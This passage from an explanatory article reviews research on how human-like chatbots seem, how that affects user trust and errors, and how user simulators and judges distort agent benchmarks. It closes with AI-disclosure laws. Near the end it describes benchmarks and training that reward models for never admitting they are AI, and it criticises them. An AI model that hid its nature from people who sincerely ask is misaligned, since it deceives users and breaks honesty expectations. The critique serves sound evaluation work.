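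Failing to understand a question also made the chatbot seem less human. The human-like version that never understood the second question averaged 2.92 out of 7 for human-likeness, below the 3.18 for the machine-like version that understood it at once. Participants knew they were using a chatbot, and failing to understand a simple request is a typical chatbot mistake. In a Turing test, by contrast, a wrong answer to a hard sum can make a machine seem human.

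Haresamudram, van As and Larsson (2025), in *Tasks Over Traits*, reached a similar conclusion from three experiments with a travel assistant. Human-like behaviour made the assistant more likeable, but it didn't significantly change how reliable, intelligent or safe participants thought it was. Whether the assistant completed the task seemed to affect their opinions most. Participants also found text more trustworthy and more human-like than voice, so adding a voice doesn't necessarily make an assistant seem more human.

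The bank's chatbot chose from prepared answers and predates today's language models. More importantly, its failure was obvious because it told people it couldn't help. Someone who gets a fluent but wrong answer about ibuprofen may not notice the error, and an error they don't notice can't lower their trust in the same way.

### More conversation, but not more trust

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of human-likeness. In its first study, 1,100 people in ten countries spent about four minutes chatting with GPT-4o in their own language about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 76% said they would prefer a more human-like system.

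This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but the participants may have had something other than tone in mind. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of participants mentioned how well the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Many people who ask for a more human-like chatbot may therefore want one that follows the conversation better, which is partly a matter of task quality. HumT can't measure this because it scores only tone.

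The second study tested the effects of a more human-like design on 2,400 participants in six countries, all of whom knew they were talking to a language model. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its speed, showed empathy and asked social questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

People rated the first version as more human and wrote modestly more to it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The chatbot also wrote more in that version, which may have encouraged longer replies. More conversation may be a success for a companion chatbot, but for a customer-service agent it could just mean that the call takes longer.

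The human-like design didn't increase trust. Participants played a game with real incentives in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the two versions received almost identical amounts. Further tests ruled out anything more than a small difference. The design also had no significant effect on how competent or intelligent people thought the chatbot was.

These averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design made people more willing to use the chatbot again and increased their reported trust. In Japan, a version with the human-like appearance and timing but a factual manner lowered both. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these results as exploratory.

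Human-like behaviour can also be distracting during shared work. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (Yin, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote with an AI editor. One version moved a visible cursor through the text and typed its suggestions letter by letter, as a colleague would in a shared document. Participants felt they understood the editor's intentions better, but some felt watched or judged.

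### Whether people miss more errors

The trust game measured whether people would risk points on the chatbot, which is different from believing what it tells them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that human-like language is the most fundamental way models encourage people to rely on them too much. It suggests that follow-up questions and displays of empathy affect how competent and trustworthy a model seems. The argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model that seems human.

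Survey answers can't provide that evidence. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025), in *Personality over Precision*, surveyed 173 people in the United States. Of these, 113 used both ChatGPT and Google daily, and 60 used only Google daily. The table shows their average agreement with four statements on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Statement | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
|---|---|---|
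| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| I'd prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, despite wrong or misleading information | 3.52 | 2.72 |
| I'd prefer ChatGPT because it is easier to use, despite wrong or misleading information | 3.54 | 2.38 |

Daily ChatGPT users leaned towards accepting some errors in exchange for human-likeness, but they were just as willing to accept them for ease of use. People who like ChatGPT may agree with anything favourable about it. The questions also warned people that the information might be wrong, whereas the danger in real use is that they don't notice the errors.

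In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), the same researchers, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, measured what people did when a chatbot helped them answer questions. Each of the 199 participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, and the chatbot was right on three and wrong on three. About half used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one that gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could check the answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

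When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version significantly more often (p = 0.03). Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement, so someone with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 58% chance with the warm one.

However, accuracy on those questions didn't fall significantly. This is possible because each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth also had no significant effect on whether people checked other sources.

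The result is the most direct evidence here that a friendly style can lead people to accept errors, but it is fairly weak. The researchers tested several outcomes, and one of them could reach p = 0.03 by chance. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore make people agree more whether the model is right or wrong, which helps them in the first case and harms them in the second. Some of the experiments on warmth training suggest that it also makes models wrong more often, which would increase the harm.

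People's existing habits had a clearer effect. Eighty-two of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. Participants who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check other sources and more likely to agree with wrong answers.

A model can mislead people without seeming human. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. They got 67% right when Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong. When Theta was wrong, they were also slightly more confident and spent about eight seconds less on each question. Theta's wrong answers may have matched what people already believed.

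How a model supports its answer can matter too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. A stiff reply that wrongly but convincingly explains why ibuprofen is safe with warfarin could be as dangerous as a friendly one. Requiring the model to link to a reliable source might protect users more than changing its tone, but none of these experiments compared the two.

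## When imitating a person is the task: simulated users

Most assistants don't need to seem human, but a user simulator does, because it stands in for the people who will use another system. Suppose a simulated patient opens by asking a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. The chatbot only has to know the answer. A real patient might just ask what to take for a headache, and the chatbot would have to find out about the warfarin. A chatbot that passes the simulated test every time could still fail to ask what else the real patient takes and recommend ibuprofen, which could put them in hospital.

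### How an easy customer changes the score

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents, which are models that can look up and change records as well as talk. A language model plays a customer who wants to return an order or change a flight, for example, and software checks whether the agent leaves the database in the right state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. Most of the general-purpose models they tried as customers gave it a higher success rate, up to 77.8%.

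The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. The simulated customers also tended to give all the details at once and rarely blamed the agent for mistakes. The gap with real customers may be even wider, because the people in this comparison were paid to play a role and had no money of their own at stake.

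Simulators can also understate an agent's success rate. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 18 shopping tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With people in the United States, the average was similar, at 45.2%, but across the six levels of difficulty the simulated and human rates differed by an average of 15 percentage points. For example, with people, the agent completed 31% of the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39% of those it had completed 60% of the time. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because the simulated rates came from only five attempts per task.

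The error averaged 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 12 for speakers of Standard American English. The same agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, it was 67% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 76% with Sonnet 4.5.

Zhou and colleagues' experiment also provides some of the missing evidence on whether human-sounding assistants complete tasks better. After each chat, people rated how human the agent seemed. Their ratings were almost the same whether or not the agent had passed the database check, so in these chats sounding human was not a sign of having completed the task. But the check is an imperfect measure of success, since people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the chats that failed it. Human-likeness might still be related to success as users judge it.

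### How MirrorBench scores a simulator

In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure how human a simulator sounds and deliberately leave out whether the assistant completes the task. They start with 795 real conversations between people and assistants. For each one, a language model summarises what the person wanted and how they behaved, and the simulator plays that person from the summary. The assistant can see the original conversation and follows its course, so the simulator faces roughly the same situation as the real person did.

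Six measures then compare the two users' messages:

| Measure | What it calculates | Most human-like result |
|---|---|---|
| MATTR | Share of different words in each stretch of 50 words | People's average |
| HD-D | Share of different words expected in a random sample of 42 | People's average |
| Yule's K | How much the user repeats words | People's average |
| GTEval | An LLM judge's rating of how closely the simulated user resembles the real one, from 0 to 1 | Near 1 |
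| Pairwise indistinguishability | How often an LLM judge picks the simulated user as the more human of the two | 50% |
| Rubric-and-Reason | How often an LLM judge, seeing only the simulated user, decides that it meets a written description of realistic behaviour | Near 100% |

The three vocabulary measures have no ideal value of their own, so MirrorBench converts each result *m* into a distance from people's average *μ*, in units of their standard deviation *σ*:

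$$z = \frac{m - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If people average 0.80 on MATTR with a standard deviation of 0.05, a simulator that scores 0.90 has a *z* of 2. Its vocabulary is too varied, which is as large a mismatch as a *z* of −2.

Claude 4 Sonnet, used as the judge, rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and itself the most human-like of six simulators on all four datasets. But on ClariQ, a dataset of clarifying questions, Claude used more varied words than people did, and on QULAC, another such dataset, every general-purpose model used less varied words. A judge can therefore rate a simulator as human-like even when its vocabulary differs measurably from people's.

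### The same simulator with different judges

Claude 4 Sonnet had ranked itself near the top, so Hathidara and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge affects the scores. They kept GPT-4o as both the simulated user and the assistant and changed only the judge. The GTEval score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, and GPT-4o gave itself the highest score. On Rubric-and-Reason, GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave scores of 96% to 98%, while the other judges gave 79% to 82%.

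The pairwise results changed even more with the judge. When GPT-4o simulated the user, the two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5, picked the simulated user over the real one more than half the time, while Claude and Gemini picked it about half the time or less. Hathidara and colleagues recommend using several judges. They chose Claude for the main results because its scores were stable and well spread out, and they found that its scores correlated moderately with people's.

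They also have the judge compare each conversation with itself, to reveal any bias, and use the results to rescale the pairwise score:

$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \frac{s - \mu_{PP}}{\mu_{HH} - \mu_{PP}}$$

Here *s* is the simulator's win rate, *μ<sub>HH</sub>* is the average win rate when a human conversation is compared with itself, and *μ<sub>PP</sub>* is the same for a simulated one. Both averages should be close to 50%, so the correction formula divides by almost zero. Because the software limits the result to between 0 and 1, a tiny difference in win rate could move a simulator from the worst possible score to the best, which makes the uncorrected win rate easier to trust.

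### Predicting what a real user would write next

Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Real or Robotic?*, compared simulators with individual users on a much larger scale. They took real conversations with a chatbot, showed a simulator the user's first message and the chatbot's reply, and asked it to write the user's next message. This produced 100,000 pairs of dialogues that differed only in that message. The simulators were open-weight models from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large.

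The simulated messages matched the real ones poorly across 21 measures, including length, punctuation, politeness and meaning. The wording of the prompt usually mattered more than the choice of model. But when 12 people tried the same task, they did better than the simulators only at matching the original users' grammar. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from the difficulty of predicting a stranger's next message, rather than from the simulators sounding artificial.

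The simulators' failure to end conversations is stronger evidence of a problem. They continued the conversation 87% to 99% of the time and did worse than chance at predicting when the real user had stopped, while people did better than chance. A simulator like this would keep talking to an agent that needs five attempts to understand a request, when a real customer might give up.

Simulators were also better at imitating users who wrote like a language model, with long, polite messages and few typos. In the version published in July 2026, Ivey and colleagues conclude that the simulators reproduce only a narrow range of human dialogue. A good test therefore needs simulated users who are varied as well as individually convincing.

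### Evolving a more realistic set of customers

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, from May 2026, describes a way to create such a group automatically, using a program that writes persona prompts in two steps. A language model first invents up to ten people for a task and gives each one traits, such as being terse or sceptical. It then expands each description into 150 to 250 words of instructions on how to behave. The customer's goal and the facts of the case stay the same.

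The researchers improved this program by trial and error, over up to 70 rounds:

1. The simulated customers talk to an agent.
2. Software measures 19 features of their messages, such as length, politeness and how often they object.
3. A classifier uses these features to estimate how likely each customer is to be human.
4. A separate coverage score measures how well the group matches the variety among real people.
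5. A language model reviews the best and worst conversations, and another edits the program.

The program's overall score is a weighted average of human-likeness and coverage. Without coverage, the search could settle on one type of customer that happens to fool the classifier. The instructions became more specific as the search went on. Some were to leave the order number out of the first message, or to answer only one question at a time. Starting the search with four cooperative traits, such as patience and trust, worked about as well, so the difficult behaviour didn't come only from the researchers' initial list.

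| | Real people | Evolved personas | Default simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 9.2 | 11.4 | 54.6 |
| Words in the first message | 20 | 13 | 72 |
| Rate of polite wording | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Judged human by readers | 80.0% | 80.4% | 46.5% |

Readers judged the evolved simulated customers to be human as often as they did real people. The sample was small (16 readers and 87 conversations), so the true rates may differ more than these results suggest, but the improvement over the default simulator is clear.

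The researchers then tested whether practice with these customers makes an agent better. They trained one copy of the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B on successful conversations with the default simulator, and another on a mixture that included the evolved personas. They tested both copies with the default simulator and with another team's four difficult customers (sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused). In a separate experiment, 36 people held 239 live chats with the two trained agents.

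| Agent | Success with default simulator | Success with difficult simulators | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 61.7% | 26.3% | not tested |
| Trained with default simulator | 65.0% | 31.7% | 29.5% |
| Trained with evolved personas too | 65.0% | 34.1% | 36.4% |

The 23% improvement that the paper reports with people is relative to the lower success rate. The absolute difference is 7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with about 120 chats per agent. A comparison that accounted for which tasks people did was more favourable, giving the agent trained with the evolved personas about twice the odds of success. That agent also took unwanted actions in fewer chats (10.2% versus 18.6%).

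The drop from 65% with the default simulator to about 30% with people is much larger than the gap Zhou and colleagues found, but the simulator's politeness can't explain all of it. The live chats also used different tasks, revealed facts to participants gradually, and ended automatically if the agent took more than 90 seconds to reply. Simulated difficult customers can also make a test harder than real life. On shopping tasks alone, they cut the untrained agent's success from 65% to 18%, but that result doesn't show whether real customers would be as hard to serve.

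### Sounding human while playing the part badly

A simulator must also pursue the right goal, reveal information when a person would, and make the decisions its character would make. It can fail at all of these while sounding human. Hathidara and colleagues found a sign of this when they replaced the full user description with a topic of three to eight words.

| Simulator and dataset | Picked as more human (full description → topic only) | Similarity to the real user (full description → topic only) |
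|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, ClariQ | 62.0% → 83.8% | 0.213 → 0.189 |
| GPT-4o, ClariQ | 41.9% → 59.1% | 0.228 → 0.219 |
| GPT-4o, ChatbotArena | 49.9% → 53.9% | 0.554 → 0.548 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, ChatbotArena | 65.2% → 64.1% | 0.446 → 0.378 |

In three of the four cases, the simulator seemed more human when it was given less information about the person it was playing. But it resembled that person less in all four, though only slightly less for GPT-4o. Hathidara and colleagues argue that a short topic is enough to produce natural messages, but that the simulator then drifts from what the user wanted.

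*CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure more directly. It gave simulated shoppers preferences and dealbreakers that determined which products each one should accept. A shopper made the right decision by choosing an acceptable product, or by leaving without buying if the sales agent hadn't offered one. The best model, GPT-5.6, was right only 73% of the time. The simulated shoppers often bought products they should have rejected, or let the sales agent's tone sway them.

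A prompt asking for more human-like language made Gemma 3 4B reveal fewer requirements in its first message (1.8 instead of 5.2, compared with 3.0 for people), but it also lowered the model's rate of correct decisions from 42% to 25%. Most of the drop came from women's clothing, where the rate fell from 81% to 36%, though the average for the other four categories also fell, from about 34% to 25%. The same kind of prompt lowered GLM-4.6V's rate from 52% to 39% and left Qwen3's almost unchanged, so the conflict between human-like language and correct decisions isn't inevitable. Training that rewarded Gemma mainly for good decisions raised its rate to 65% on product types it hadn't trained on, but didn't make its wording more like people's.

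Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt based on their findings about real customers. Its behavior became more human in some ways, but its overall match with people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four small models that other teams had trained to simulate users or behave like people also matched people poorly. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The actual agent succeeded less often with these four models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following instructions. An agent's lower score with a simulator may therefore reflect the simulator's errors rather than realistic user behavior.

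Separate ratings make such failures easier to see. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 3, that annotators in *VISTA* gave three versions of a simulated student seeking help from an education company. One version looked up information through direct software requests, another clicked through the website, and the third could do both.

| Simulated student | Human-likeness | Coherence | Goal consistency |
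|---|---|---|---|
| Software requests only | 2.10 | 2.68 | 2.36 |
| Website only | 2.18 | 2.70 | 2.16 |
| Both | 2.26 | 2.74 | 2.38 |

The website-only student sounded slightly more human than the one that used software requests, but was less consistent about its goal. With 50 conversations per version, both differences could be due to chance. An LLM judge rated the website-only student as more consistent about its goal (99.7% versus 97.8%), so automatic scoring might have missed the problem.

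An example in *VISTA* shows that a simulator can hide an agent's fault by revealing too much. A shopping agent asked a simulated customer for an order number. The simulator version that could use both methods gave only the number, and the agent wrongly concluded that the order didn't exist. The website-only version also volunteered other account details it had found while browsing. Those details helped the agent complete the return, so the test missed the fault.

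Software can at least ensure that a simulated customer gives the agent enough information. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) split each customer's goal into pieces and track which ones the customer has mentioned. If the simulator tries to end the conversation early, it has to supply the rest, and the researchers regenerate any conversation that still lacks something essential. This let them make customers impatient, chatty, unclear or unreasonable in their requests without withholding information the agent needed. The agents' success rates still fell significantly. But this check would not have caught the customer in *VISTA*, who supplied everything the agent needed and more.

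## How to report human-likeness so that it cannot hide poor performance

A pharmacy choosing a chatbot for its website wants one that is pleasant to talk to and gives correct answers about drugs such as warfarin. If an evaluator combines both qualities into one ranking, the method can determine which chatbot comes first. The evaluator could average the measures, give no credit for conversations with a serious failure, or rank only the chatbots that reach a minimum standard of task success. The evaluator could also publish the measures separately instead of combining them.

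### Three models and four rules

Suppose three models each handle the same 100 conversations with pharmacy customers. Readers rate human-likeness from 0 to 100. A conversation qualifies if it contains no dangerous advice, and it succeeds if the customer also gets a correct and complete answer.

| Model | Human-likeness | Qualification rate | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70% | 66% |
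| B | 80 | 95% | 45% |
| C | 50 | 92% | 84% |

Model A chats like a friend but gives dangerous advice in 30 conversations. Model B is pleasant and cautious, and often only tells customers to ask a pharmacist. Model C is stiff and usually right. The table shows each model's result under each rule, assuming each model sounds equally human in all its conversations.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
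| Equal average of the three measures | 77.0 | 73.3 | 75.3 | A |
| Validity gate: human-likeness, or zero if the conversation doesn't qualify | 66.5 | 76.0 | 46.0 | B |
| At least 80% task success, then the most human-like | Fails | Fails | Passes | C |
| Human-likeness and task success, published separately | 95 and 66% | 80 and 45% | 50 and 84% | Reader decides |

If the three scores are weighted equally, A wins because its 45-point lead over C on human-likeness outweighs its deficits of 22 points on qualification and 18 on task success. If task success counts double, C wins with 77.5 to A's 74.3. The winner therefore depends on the weights, and there is no obvious way to set them, because nobody can say how much friendliness compensates for a customer's internal bleeding.

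The validity gate multiplies a model's human-likeness by the share of its conversations that qualify. This lowers A's score by almost a third and puts B first, even though B completes fewer than half of its tasks. B can pass the gate without helping the user, because telling someone to ask their pharmacist never counts as dangerous advice. Making the gate stricter doesn't solve the problem. If only successful conversations earned credit, A would come first with 62.7, followed by C with 42 and B with 36, because a very human-like model can still make up for many failures.

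A minimum standard prevents this because a model that falls below it fails, however human-like it is. If the minimum success rate is 80%, only C passes. At 65%, A would also pass and would then win on human-likeness, despite its 30 dangerous conversations. The standard should therefore cover the qualification rate too, and evaluators should set it before they see any results. They also need enough conversations. With 84 successes out of 100, C's true rate could be from about 76% to 90%, and it would take about 400 conversations at the same rate to be reasonably sure that C is above 80%.

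Reporting the measures separately lets readers decide which model suits them. A pharmacy would presumably choose C, while a company making game characters might prefer A. Human-likeness and task success aren't enough here, because A beats B on both and neither measure reveals A's dangerous advice. It is best to publish all three measures and, if someone has to pick one model, to apply the minimum standard first.

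### Scores that leave out the failures

A gate does little good if the evaluator averages only the conversations that passed it. Model A would then score 95 instead of 66.5 and go back to first place.

Leaving out failures can even reward a model for failing. Suppose two models write equally well, scoring 95 in each of 50 easy conversations and 75 in each of 50 hard ones. The first always passes the gate and averages 85. The second contradicts itself in 40 of the hard conversations and fails the gate in those, so only ten hard ones count:

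$$\frac{50 \times 95 + 10 \times 75}{60} \approx 91.7$$

The less reliable model scores almost seven points higher because its failures removed most of the conversations in which it would have scored 75. If the 40 failures count as zero, its average drops to 55.

Song and colleagues recommend reporting validity and quality separately, because a model can sound human whenever it avoids a serious failure and still be unreliable. But their results tables cover only valid conversations and don't report how many there were. If evaluators publish the share of valid conversations next to the average score, readers can calculate the score with failures counted as zero. Comparing two models only on conversations that both completed would also be fairer, because otherwise one model may be scored on an easier set than the other. The shared set may still be easier than the full test.

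### Two verdicts on every reply

Even honest averages hide how far the human-sounding replies and the successful ones overlap, so evaluators need to judge each reply on both questions. Here are two more invented models, with 100 replies each:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Seems human and succeeds | 65 | 40 |
| Seems human but fails | 5 | 30 |
| Succeeds but seems like a machine | 5 | 30 |
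| Seems like a machine and fails | 25 | 0 |

Models X and Y both sound human in 70% of replies and succeed in 70%, so a report with only those two figures would make them look identical. But X fails in 7% of its human-sounding replies (5 out of 70), while Y fails in 43% (30 out of 70). A report should give the number of replies in each of the four categories (human-sounding or not, successful or not) and prominently display the failure rate among human-sounding replies.

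The counts also need margins of error. The true rate of replies that seem human but fail is probably 2% to 11% for X and 22% to 40% for Y, so 100 replies are enough to tell the two apart. The margins would be wider if many of the replies came from the same few conversations, since a model that misinterprets a customer's first message may get the next five replies wrong too. Evaluators can allow for this by resampling whole conversations instead of single replies.

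Different people should judge task quality and human-likeness. For example, a pharmacist can check medication advice, preferably from a summary in a neutral tone, while ordinary readers judge how human the reply sounds. If one person does both, a warm tone may make a wrong answer seem better. Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed more often with a warm chatbot's mistakes.

LLM judges need similar separation, and they shouldn't come from the same family as the model they are scoring. For AnthroBench, Ibrahim and colleagues used judges from three families to guard against the biases of any one. In pilot tests, they found that judges' labels were more precise when the instructions gave only examples of what doesn't count as a behaviour. Adding examples of what does count produced more false positives. Evaluators should therefore publish the judges' instructions and check a sample of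 the labels against people's.

### A fair comparison

The pool should include unlabelled human replies to the same questions, and these should go through both judgements. Without them, readers can't tell whether a human-likeness rating of 50 is low or typical of a real pharmacist. The human replies also give a baseline for task success. If pharmacists answer 97% of the questions correctly, C's 84% is less impressive.

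Evaluators should control for length because short replies tend to seem more human. The simplest way is to give every model and person the same word limit. But a limit can exclude useful information, such as which signs of bleeding need urgent care, so evaluators should repeat the test without the limit and report both results.

Developers need to measure human-likeness and accuracy with the same prompt, since adding a persona alone roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in the three-party Turing test. Otherwise, a developer could test human-likeness with a slangy persona and accuracy with a plain prompt, then truthfully publish two excellent scores that no user would get from the same chatbot. The fairest choice is the prompt the product uses.

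Models trained to sound human need extra tests on tasks very different from their training data, because success on familiar questions can hide a loss elsewhere, such as the drop in instruction-following in Çalık and Akkuş's models. These tests could reasonably include strict formatting, long conversations that require the model to remember facts, and factual questions from users who mention a feeling or a mistaken belief. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found errors on this last kind of question that standard knowledge benchmarks mostly missed. Developers should also train a second copy of the model on the same conversations in their original tone, to see whether the tone or the training itself caused any loss.

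### When honesty about being an AI costs points

Some human-likeness tests penalise a model for telling the truth about itself, and better statistics can't fix this. AnthroDial's gate, for example, gives a conversation a score of zero if the model admits to being an AI, just as it does for dangerous advice. Turing tests also discourage honesty, though less directly, because a witness that admits to being a machine loses.

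Both rules make sense for measuring imitation. In AnthroDial, a model that says it is an AI has broken character, and there is no person in the chat to deceive. In a Turing test, the judge has agreed to take part and knows that a machine may be present.

A model may get a low human-likeness score because it can't sound like a person, or because it can but discloses that it is a machine. Evaluators can separate these cases by reporting the number of conversations in which the model disclosed this. They can also tell raters beforehand that the speaker is a machine and ask how human-like it sounds, so that disclosure reveals nothing new.

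Using the same rule for training causes a bigger problem. Song and colleagues fine-tuned their models on conversations that had passed the gate, so the models learned from thousands of examples in which the speaker rarely or never admits to being an AI. They write that a deployed system should disclose that it is an AI and avoid implying that it is human, and that deployment policy has to stay separate from optimising for the benchmark. But a deployed model keeps what it learned in training, and they report no test of whether theirs would tell a real user that it is an AI.

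### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems but did not change this date. The only grace period, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, gave older systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. It did not delay the requirement to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

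Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough to tell users that the system is an AI. A vague label such as "assistant" or a line in the terms and conditions isn't enough. Companion chatbots and services that give health advice will probably need to repeat the notice. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature or seems likely to be confused about it, so a banner wouldn't make up for a chatbot that claims to be human when asked.

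Human-likeness scores could also affect whether a provider can use the exception. The European Commission wants providers to rely on obviousness only when an average user would have "almost no doubt left", and it lists human-like writing and voices among the things that make it less obvious that a user is dealing with an AI. A company that advertises how often people mistake its chatbot for a person would find it hard to argue that no notice is needed.

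California's law on companion chatbots, *CA SB243*, has a similar trigger. An operator must give clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and annual reporting starts on 1 July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*.

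An identity judgement is the more relevant evidence under this law, because a user can find a voice very human-like and still know it belongs to a machine. But a Turing test with a persona prompt doesn't test a product directly, so a useful version would show people the actual product, with its usual labels and instructions, and ask what they think they are talking to.

China has moved in the same direction. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules that would require providers of human-like AI services to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI. The draft also called for pop-up reminders when someone first uses the service or shows signs of depending on it too much.

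Some developers limit how far their models may pose as human. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic lets businesses give Claude a different name and personality, but tells it never to deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. A user who sets up a role-play and asks a character whether he is human probably isn't asking sincerely. In a Turing test, a model that answers honestly will lose whenever the judge asks and believes the answer. It isn't obvious how a model should apply the rule there, because the judge really wants to know but has also agreed to be fooled.

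### Testing imitation without deploying it

The usual defence of these tests is that researchers can measure imitation among consenting participants without putting a deceptive product on the market. European policy partly supports this. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, and an example from the European Commission is almost exactly a spoken Turing test. Researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation don't have to reveal which is which.

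However, the exemption is narrow, and the disclosure rules apply if the same system also has another use. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a study that adds its own persona prompt to a commercial model, since the model is on the market but the version with the persona isn't. The Act separately exempts testing before a system's release, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company that secretly put a human-sounding agent on its customer line to see who noticed would be unlikely to qualify, and those customers wouldn't have consented.

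User simulators are easier to defend. Their messages go to another model, and the Commission's guidelines don't cover exchanges between machines that aren't meant to reach a person. A simulated customer can therefore stay in character without misleading anyone. Practice patients fall in between. A medical student should know from the start that the patient is an AI, so that a realistic performance doesn't deceive them. If the student stops the exercise and sincerely asks whether the patient is an AI, it should still answer truthfully.

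Consent to a test doesn't cover how the model is used afterwards. Before releasing a model trained to imitate people, developers should check whether it still describes itself truthfully. They could have users ask questions such as "are you a real person?", "can I meet you?" or "is there someone I can talk to instead of a bot?", both early and late in a conversation, and report how often the model says it is an AI. A test for a public product could reverse AnthroDial's gate and give a zero to any conversation in which the model denies being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It could also disqualify invented experience that people might rely on, such as a claim to have taken a drug safely.

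### Rating how human a product seems

Disclosure may not be enough, because people can respond socially to a machine even when they know it is one. Peter, West and Riemer (2025), in *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, therefore propose testing how human-like AI systems are and requiring companies to publish a rating. Legislators could then decide what level is acceptable in different settings and for different age groups. They wrote in May 2025 that no test yet measured the degree of human-likeness. Several scales now do, including AnthroBench, HumT and HL16Q, but they measure different kinds of human-likeness, so a regulator would have to decide which kind matters.

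A single rating, like a single average, would hide important differences. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that human-like behaviours carry very different risks and advise against treating them all alike. Saying "I" is fairly harmless, while claims of feelings or experiences may lead people to rely on a system too much, and displays of attachment may encourage dependence. Agreeing with a vulnerable user's false beliefs could reinforce delusions. A chatbot that says "I" in every reply and one that occasionally professes love could get the same total, so a label would need separate figures for at least claims to be human, claims to have feelings, and ordinary warmth.

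The figures would also need to come from the product as people use it. In AnthroBench, the four models behaved most like humans in conversations about friendship and life coaching, and less so in those about careers and general planning. A rating from travel-planning chats would therefore understate how human the same model seems to a lonely user. Ratings could also backfire, since a company that sells AI companions might advertise a high score.

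Legislators have started to treat age groups differently, though without using such ratings. California enacted another chatbot law in September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to provide mental health resources and alert parents to threats of self-harm. None of the measures he describes limits how human a chatbot may seem. A time limit is easier to enforce than a cap on human-likeness because time is simple to measure, while a cap would need a score that didn't change much with the choice of judges, prompts or reply lengths.
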